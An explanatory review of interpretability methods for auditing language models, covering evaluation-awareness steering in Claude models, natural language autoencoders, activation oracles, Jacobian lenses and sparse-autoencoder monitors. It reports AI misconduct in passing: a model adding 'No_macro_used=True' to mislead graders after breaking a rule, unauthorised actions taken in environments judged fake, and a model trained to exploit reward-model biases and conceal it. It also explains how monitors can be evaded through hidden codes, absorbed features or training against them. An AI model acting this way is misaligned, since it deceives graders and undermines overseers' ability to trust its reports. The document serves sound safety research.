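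*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the written version of the argument, overstates the evidence. It says suppression revealed misalignment at a rate of "roughly 8%", but that was close to the maximum rather than typical. It also says Sonnet 4.5 chose the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suspects that recognising a test makes its ethical principles more salient. The experiment was still useful because it gave Anthropic a reason to distrust a perfect score before releasing the model.

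### Later Claude models

Anthropic removed scenarios that resembled honeypots from the training of a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. An early version mentioned being tested less often, but the final model did so about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the model's sense of being tested increased misaligned behaviour only slightly in a few settings, although the vectors and tests differed somewhat from those used for Sonnet 4.5. In the automated audits, random features also increased misaligned behaviour, though less, so some of the effect came from disturbing the activations in general. Some vectors improved the model's behaviour on tests of sycophancy and of cooperation with deceiving users.

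The researchers also looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They suppressed evaluation awareness, and separately refusal, while the model answered practical biology questions. Neither change significantly affected its scores, so there was no sign that evaluation awareness or refusal was causing the model to underperform.

Some of the prompts for these vectors came from work by Hua and colleagues. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently in tests. Researchers can use such models to check suppression because they know how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, and can see whether steering produces that behaviour.

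For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic improved the controls by building them in the same way as the real vectors, but from neutral pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The vector that contrasts testing with conversation made the model cooperate more with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators. The other vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. Misaligned actions stayed near zero in tests of research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, and blackmail.

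Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6's sense of being tested may be part of how it recognises attempts at misuse. If so, it would also protect real users, and suppressing it during tests would make the model look worse than it is.

The researchers also checked whether suppression had removed the model's awareness of being tested or only its remarks about it. They used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. On the blackmail test, suppression nearly eliminated the remarks, but the oracle's descriptions still often indicated unspoken awareness. This measure may overstate how often the model was aware, because a transcript counted if the oracle mentioned testing at any one of 50 sampled tokens. If the oracle did so by mistake at 2% of tokens, and these mistakes were independent, 64% of transcripts would count even if the model was never aware of being tested.

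METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 and recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply. Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card, suppression again mainly increased cooperation with misuse, and the steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on testing significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

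For the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for unspoken thoughts about testing in an early version of the model. The card's section on model internals doesn't include a suppression experiment. In some transcripts, the autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it considered its environment fake and recognised an opening for an unauthorised action, but it took the action anyway. Evaluation awareness therefore doesn't always improve behaviour, and suppressing it in cases like these could make a model behave better.

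## Natural language autoencoders: translating activations into text for an audit

In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, researchers had to choose which signals to suppress and work out what each one meant. The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic later used on Fable 5.1 turn an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method in May. An auditor can read the paragraphs without deciding in advance what to look for. But the paragraphs often contain false statements, so the auditor has to work out which parts to believe.

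### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The describing model (the "activation verbalizer") gets a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector, with the activation inserted where a token's vector would normally go. It then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The rebuilding model (the "activation reconstructor") estimates the original activation from this description alone.

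Training minimises the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt activation ĥ:

L = average of |h − ĥ|².

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²).

For example, the toy probe's four training activations, (3,1), (5,1), (1,1) and (1,3), average (2.5,1.5), and their average squared distance from that point is 3.5. If every rebuilt activation is a distance of 1 from its target, the loss is 1 and the FVE is 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. In the real system, the researchers first scale every activation to length 1.

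### The warm start and reinforcement learning

A fresh copy of the model hasn't been trained to read a middle-layer activation among its input tokens, so it responds with nonsense. The researchers therefore started with supervised examples. They cut texts off at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then summarised what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at that point to predict what came next. The researchers trained the describing model to produce the summary from the activation, and the rebuilding model to do the reverse. This warm start usually gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

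Opus 4.5 wrote its summaries without access to any activations, so the describing model is first trained to imitate guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The describing model then improves through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reward for each is minus the squared error of the reconstruction. If the activation is (3,1) and two descriptions lead to the reconstructions (3,2) and (1,1), their rewards are −1 and −4, so the first description becomes more likely. Meanwhile, the rebuilding model learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty discourages large departures from the describing model's earlier way of writing.

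The finished autoencoders reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, a day and a half of training on 16 GPUs raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. Suppose the describing model wrote "perfume" whenever an activation came from a text about poison, and the rebuilding model learned to interpret "perfume" as poison. The reconstruction could be perfect, but the description would mislead a human reader.

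Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves in general that no reconstruction score can guarantee that readers will take the right meaning from the descriptions. If someone consistently relabels the words in every description, and the rebuilding model undoes the relabelling, every reconstruction score stays the same. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, similarly argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does.

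Denamganaï also cites some experimental evidence of this, from a study of an autoencoder whose starting point made it produce implausible claims. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as the standard one, but judges rated only about a tenth as many of its claims as plausible. The descriptions of Claude's activations probably read like sensible English mainly because of the warm start and the penalty, so their plausibility is weak evidence that they are true.

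### Two puzzles in the audit of Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user who mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In all five conversations they examined, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model wrote in it. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

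The model seemed fixated on a language with little reason to be, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found training examples that matched this description. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the examples exist whether or not the autoencoder is accurate. Retraining the model without them would be a better test.

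In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 before using the tool. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

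They checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model processed the problem, and it influenced the final answer more than the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result did. This supports the claim about where the answer came from, but it doesn't test whether the model represented its answer as deceptive.

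Motives are harder to check. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, used one anyway, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The descriptions suggested the model meant the line to mislead whoever graded the task. The script shows the model broke the rule, but the evidence about its motive comes mostly from the descriptions.

### Editing a description to change the model

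Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether changing a description could change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The descriptions already mentioned a rabbit at the end of the first line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the rebuilding model and used the difference between the results, Δ, as a steering vector:

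h′ = h + α|h| Δ/|Δ|.

Dividing by |Δ| keeps only the direction of the difference, and α sets the size of the change relative to the activation's length. If the original description gives (3,1) and the edited one gives (3,3), then Δ = (0,2). With α = 0.5, an activation of length 4 moves by 2 in the direction (0,1).

When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But it worked only about half the time and produced some odd lines, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This may be because the plan to rhyme is spread over several tokens or has more influence at another layer.

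The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector might have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector, although the edit added no instruction to choose an odd number. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

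These experiments show that the rebuilding model can turn a change of wording into a vector with a matching effect, but they are weaker evidence that the original descriptions were accurate. The rebuilding model is a copy of a language model that already represents the concept of a mouse, so it might produce a working "mouse" vector even from an inaccurate description.

### Hidden codes and false claims

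The two models could develop a private code that hides information in the choice of words or the order of the points. To look for one, the researchers rewrote the descriptions before passing them to the rebuilding model. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Shortening them to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but that also removes ordinary information. The researchers therefore found little sign of a code, although they expect that enough further training would produce one.

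False claims were a much bigger problem. For example, the autoencoder's output wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Errors like this, with an invented detail that fits the text's theme, were typical. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations.

The researchers found two other signs of whether a claim is true. Removing a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used for judging individual claims. True claims also recurred more often when the researchers ran the autoencoder on each of the last ten tokens of a text. Recurrence doesn't prove that a claim is true, because neighbouring activations are similar and the describing model could make the same mistake about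 several of them.

All these checks concern claims about the input text, which an auditor can verify by reading that text. Claims about what the model represents but hasn't written are more useful in an audit, but the auditor has no text to compare them with. The describing model may invent motives in these claims, just as it invents quotations.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while Anthropic trained its autoencoders. But in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported claims increased with standard training on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. They slowed the increase by training the describing model to convey the range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single best guess.

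### Raising and lowering evaluation awareness

The researchers also used the autoencoder to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't express. To check the results, they changed conditions that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test, and saw whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They used this indirect check because nobody can directly observe the model's true beliefs. Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested depends on an honest answer, and the question may also lead it to notice clues it hadn't used before.

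For each transcript, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. Another language model judged whether each description indicated awareness of being tested, and a transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested more often in tests than in real use. They did so in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and under 1% on real conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data. The method flagged two of 50 internal Anthropic coding sessions,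 and both were about designing tests.

The researchers also steered the model with the evaluation-awareness vectors from its pre-deployment audit. Across six tests, adding the vectors increased measured awareness and subtracting them reduced it. Finally, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone working in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

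Counting a transcript because of one description in 50 could produce many false alarms, as with the activation oracle in the earlier audit of Opus 4.6. This is less of a concern if fewer than 1% of real conversations are flagged. In that case, assuming errors are independent, the judge wrongly detects awareness in fewer than about one in 5,000 descriptions, which is too few for random false alarms to explain the 26%.

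The results could still partly reflect the format of the text. Problems from SWE-bench look unlike most conversations, and rewriting an exam question as a chat message removes the exam format. The judge was supposed to ignore descriptions that only mentioned a format, but the distinction is subtle. Format can't easily explain the steering result, because steering leaves the prompt unchanged. But that result shows only that the descriptions respond to the vectors, and it is also uncertain whether the vectors represent a belief about being tested.

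The percentages don't measure how strongly or how often the model believed it was in a test. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions indicated awareness. The short passage where it mentioned this was often outside the 50 tokens, and even the descriptions of tokens near the passage showed no awareness. An auditor therefore can't treat a lack of descriptions indicating awareness as evidence that the model suspected nothing.

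### An audit of a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions help with a complete audit. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other Anthropic researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models (the models that score a language model's answers during training). The target then learned to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so.

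An automated auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the target and use tools. It succeeded if it discovered that the target knew about these biases and was exploiting them. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, it got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

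The auditor still failed in at least 85% of its investigations. Five independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would have about an even chance of producing at least one success, but a real auditor would then have to work out which of the five reports was right. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found. When the auditor could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, it found them almost immediately and the autoencoder gave no benefit.

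The researchers also made the autoencoder from copies of the misaligned model, so the describing model's weights already contained information about the invented paper. Some of the revealing descriptions may have come from those weights instead of the activations. To test this, an auditor could give the same describing model activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether it still mentions reward-model biases. Descriptions that came from the weights could still help detect a hidden motive, but they would be evidence of what the describing model had learned rather than of what the activations contained.

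### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation, such as whether it represents the input as a test. Researchers train the oracle on questions with known answers. For example, they may give a model a hidden instruction, record its activations and ask the oracle what the instruction was. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million training examples, and training the oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 GPU-hours.

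A specific question is convenient, but it hints at the answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may answer "yes" just because that sounds plausible. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tries to reduce bias from the order of the options by asking about "evaluation or deployment" in both orders.

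In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that better training data and other changes made oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. They also point out that an oracle may recover the original text from the activation and answer from that text, which makes it hard to test whether the oracle can detect anything else. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can leave an oracle unable to describe particular concepts, even when the activation contains them.

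An auditor can estimate how likely an oracle's answer is to be right. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on finding secret words that researchers had trained into models. When the oracles answered in free text, how often an answer recurred among 20 attempts best predicted whether it was right. If the auditor could list the possible words in advance, scoring each one directly worked better.

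The Jacobian lens produces a list of words instead of a description or an answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a slight change in each input of a computation changes each output. Averaging these tables over many tokens gives a fixed linear formula for each layer, which converts an activation into word scores. For instance, suppose that increasing an activation's first number by 1 raises the score of "football" by 2 on average, and increasing its second number by 1 lowers the score by 1. The activation (4, 2) then gives "football" a score of 2 × 4 − 2 = 6.

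*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, an outside study from September 2026, asked models to think of a sport without naming it. One model wrote about the thud of a boot against a sphere, and at a middle layer the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54. The older logit lens, which treats a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer, found only fragments of punctuation.

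Some tokens make the average Jacobian noisy. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a refinement, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and learns how to weight them, mostly by discarding groups that give poor results. It found the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. Both lenses are simple formulas, so they have less room to introduce made-up details than a language model does, but they output lists of words, which can't express who did what to whom, or why.

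### Tests by other researchers

Denamganaï tested whether descriptions help a reader tell a true account of a conversation from a similar false one. The experiment used autoencoders released by Anthropic and about 90 real conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote a short, true account of each conversation and several false versions that changed one or two details. Monitors then ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence.

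Some false accounts are easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï measured the gain over a floor, the score a monitor gets with evidence from the wrong conversation:

gain = (score − floor) / (perfect score − floor).

If the floor is 0.50 and the descriptions raise the score to 0.56, the gain is 0.06/0.50, or 12%.

| What the language model judge read | Gain in ranking true accounts above false ones |
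|---|---|
| Descriptions of Qwen's activations | 12% |
| Descriptions of Gemma's activations | about 25% |
| An activation oracle's answer | 19% |
| Words from the logit lens | at most 7% |
| The transcript itself | 92% to 100% |

Monitors did much better at working out which conversation a description came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. This fits the training objective, which rewards a description for identifying its activation but not for ruling out similar false claims. It also fits Anthropic's finding that themes are more reliable than details.

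An auditor can read the transcript directly, so Denamganaï also tested the autoencoder on a question the transcript doesn't settle: whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. Neither is independent of Anthropic, since Bazzani was in its fellows programme and Mossing works there and helped write the original paper. Neither longer training nor a better design made it easier to detect a hint's influence from the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe is evidence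 against this, at least for the two models in that study, whose activations contained the information even though the descriptions didn't.

Other results are more encouraging. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, took models trained to conceal a secret word and subtracted the original models' activations from theirs. Descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of the models. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B guess an author's age or native language, or the period when a book was written. It was usually more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so a capable auditor might gain little from the descriptions in such cases.

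Bazzani and Mossing also found that training for longer can make an autoencoder less useful. Its descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. Fifty extra training steps with a reward for true claims made the descriptions more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the describing model avoided mistakes by writing vague descriptions. A developer who reports a higher FVE or a lower rate of false claims should also show that the descriptions still contain the information an auditor needs.

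### Monitors in production

A natural language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens to describe one activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by describing the average of many neighbouring activations. Averaging made it easier to detect that a model was inventing information over a long passage, but harder to find a secret word that was prominent at only one token.

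Demand for such tools is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on safety work that could prove useful within 6 to 18 months, instead of trying to explain neural networks completely. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. Training a model against its monitor can also make the monitor unreliable, because training rewards any change that lowers the monitor's score, including one that hides the bad behaviour without removing it.

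According to Lindsey's December update, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

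## Sparse autoencoders and neurons: the search for units with a stable meaning

A natural language autoencoder describes a whole activation at once. In an older approach, researchers try to split each activation into units that each stand for one concept. If a unit stood only for "the user wants to build a weapon", a monitor could simply watch that unit. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a more ambitious hope, that researchers could list every feature in a model and so check claims such as "this model will never lie". Researchers have looked for such units in the model's own neurons and in sparse autoencoders, which are dictionaries trained for this purpose.

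### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every number is zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses the method to find kinds of text that one language model handles better than another, gives the standard formulas:

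f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in f corresponds to one dictionary entry, and each entry has its own direction, a column of W_dec. Researchers treat the entries as features. Paulo and Belrose's dictionary for Llama 3 8B had about 131,000 entries.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the active entries:

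L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

Suppose the activation is (3,4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8). The decoder can rebuild the activation exactly from the first two entries, at strengths 3 and 4, or from the last one alone, at strength 5. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single entry, so training favours the single entry. If its strength were only 4, the reconstruction would be (2.4,3.2), and the loss would rise to 1.4, with 1 from the reconstruction error and 0.4 from the penalty. Another common design, TopK, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, which limits the number of active entries instead of their size.

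The penalty makes sense if a model uses only a few of its many concepts on any one token. But low loss doesn't guarantee that an entry matches a concept. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them. If harmful answers always contained chemical jargon, a sparse autoencoder too might fail to separate the harm from the jargon.

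### Labels from the strongest examples

The autoencoder learns its features without labels. To label a feature, a program collects the texts that activate it most, and a language model writes a short explanation of what they have in common. Paulo and Belrose tested each explanation by giving a language model 100 passages on which the feature was active and 100 on which it wasn't, and scoring how well the model could use the explanation to tell them apart. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, the average score was 0.72 out of 1, and a quarter of the features scored below 0.62.

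Labels based on a feature's strongest examples are little evidence of what its weaker activations mean. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that small activations often don't seem interpretable, but a monitor with a low threshold would act on them.

A good average score also doesn't show that the features play any part in the model's computation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, explanations of the resulting features scored about as well as those for trained models. This may be because even a random network produces different activations for different words, so a feature that responds to one word is easy to label.

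### Different random starts, different features

Paulo and Belrose tested whether a sparse autoencoder's features depend on the random weights it starts training with. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the initial weights.

The order of features in each dictionary is arbitrary, so an algorithm paired features across the two dictionaries one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. It did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features met this standard, and only 30% did in the larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B.

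These are some of the pairs from Pythia:

| Cosine | Label in one dictionary | Label of its closest match in the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" |
| 0.75 | Percent signs | Percent signs |
| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions in legal citations | Punctuation marks |
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations | Single characters or short strings inside longer words |

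The label about Supreme Court citations scored 0.865, so it describes its feature well, but the other dictionary has no similar feature. Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

Two dictionaries can hold the same information even when a feature in one has no match in the other. One might divide legal text by country and the other by type of court, and both could rebuild the activations equally well. Overlap rose with longer training and fell as dictionaries got larger, and autoencoders with the size penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a list of the features the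 model "truly" uses.

An auditor who finds no deception feature has only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception, because a dictionary trained from a different random initialization might have included such a feature. A developer who cites a feature in a safety claim also has to supply the dictionary, because an auditor who trains a new one may not find the same feature.

### Splitting and absorption

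A feature's scope also depends on how many entries the dictionary has. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work in which a larger dictionary replaced one feature with several more specific ones, an effect called feature splitting.

A toy example shows why training would do this. Suppose that texts about nerve agents have the activation (3,1) and texts about explosives have (3,−1). A dictionary with one entry might use (1,0), a general "weapons" feature with strength 3 on both. This leaves an error of 1 on each text, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 1.3. With two entries, one pointing along each activation, the error disappears and the loss falls to about 0.32, but the general feature is gone. If the two subjects are equally common, a monitor that watches only the nerve-agent feature misses half of the texts about weapons. The operator could watch both features, but would first have to find them,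 and a large dictionary might have dozens of such weapons features.

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still exists. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may stay at zero on "lion" because the specific one activates instead.

The penalty on active entries encourages this. Suppose most words with L have the activation (1,0), while "lion" has (1,1). Both of these dictionaries rebuild "lion" perfectly:

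| Directions of the two features | "Starts with L" on "lion" | "Lion" on "lion" | Penalty (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| (1,0) and (0.71,0.71) | 0 | 1.41 | 0.14 |

The loss is lower when the general feature does not activate on "lion". The encoder can achieve this by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which gives 1 for an ordinary word starting with L and 0 for "lion".

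Suppose a monitor uses a feature for dangerous chemicals, and 200 of 1,000 harmful requests are about a nerve agent that has its own feature. If the general feature doesn't activate on those 200, the monitor misses at least 20% of the harmful requests. Lowering the threshold can't recover them, because they score zero, the same as a request about gardening. The gaps may also occur where they do the most harm, because giving a subject its own feature reduces the autoencoder's loss most when the subject is common in the training data.

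The usual way of labelling features can't reveal absorption, since it uses only texts on which the feature is active. To find absorption, an auditor has to list specific cases that the label should cover and check whether the feature is active on each. How often absorption occurs seems to vary. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of it in their own autoencoders, but they caution that researchers had mostly used the existing test on the residual stream, while their autoencoders read the output of a different part of the model.

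### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful despite these flaws by comparing them with ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They thought the autoencoders might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

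The training set had 4,046 examples. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, and some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to count its words. The 3,850 examples used to test distribution shift came from other datasets and used other tricks, such as asking the model to repeat the harmful text in capitals. The labels depended on what the user wanted, not on whether the model refused.

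The linear probes were nearly perfect, including on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The autoencoders had been trained on ordinary text, so the researchers trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap.

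They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This probe was significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts too, which suggests that the reconstructions lose some information about harmful intent that better labels or a better choice of features couldn't restore.

The experiment doesn't show why the features did badly. The autoencoder may have failed to find the model's concept of harmful intent, or the model may have no such single concept, in which case the linear probe works by combining many others. The probe was the better monitor and took much less work to build.

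The autoencoders did help the researchers clean their data. Some features revealed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and the researchers removed these differences before the final comparison. Removing them slightly favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned the same patterns. But the 2025 study *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found such flaws about as well with simpler methods. Its autoencoder probes beat the alternatives on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement.

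Smith and colleagues' team at Google DeepMind then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Their own result influenced the decision less than several other studies with similar findings, including AxBench, in which sparse autoencoders steered models less effectively than a difference of means. The team had made its wider turn to pragmatic interpretability by the end of 2025, but it didn't abandon sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia, a public library of their features, lists a later set that the company released for Gemma 3.

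### What defenders propose

Most defenders of sparse autoencoders don't dispute these results but recommend a different use. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues that recommends using the autoencoders to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what someone already thought to look for. Anthropic's researchers used autoencoders for discovery in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. A missing or badly divided feature does less damage in such a search than in a monitor, because the researchers use other methods to test what they find.

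One reader objected more broadly to Google DeepMind's change of direction. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the reader argued that it's nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. That is a reason to fund the research, but it doesn't make today's features reliable enough for a monitor.

Some of the flaws also look fixable. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka autoencoders, which seemed to have substantially reduced absorption. These train several nested dictionaries, and the smallest must reconstruct the activation on its own. In the toy example, if the smallest dictionary contains only "starts with L", its error on "lion" is 2 when that feature is inactive and 1 when it is active at strength 1. Adding this error to the penalty gives 2.14 for the dictionary with absorption and 1.20 for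 the one without it, so training now favors keeping the general feature active.

Work at Anthropic in 2026 addressed other weaknesses. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report in the May issue of *Circuits Updates* that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. This could help researchers avoid features that detect a concept but don't influence the output. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) introduced autoencoders that work with averages over a whole conversation turn, which may suit properties such as a user's intent better than single tokens do.

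### The case for ordinary neurons

Other researchers would rather not train a dictionary at all. A neuron is one of the units in a layer's feedforward network, or MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. In the models discussed here, a neuron computes one number,

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

and adds a·w to the residual stream. The lists g, u and w are fixed by training. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can be negative, in which case the neuron adds a multiple of −w.

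SiLU acts on each neuron separately, so researchers can't rotate the neurons as they can the residual stream. Two auditors of the same model will therefore find the same neurons, without depending on a random start. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects. For the same reason, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) still consider dictionaries a promising alternative in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*.

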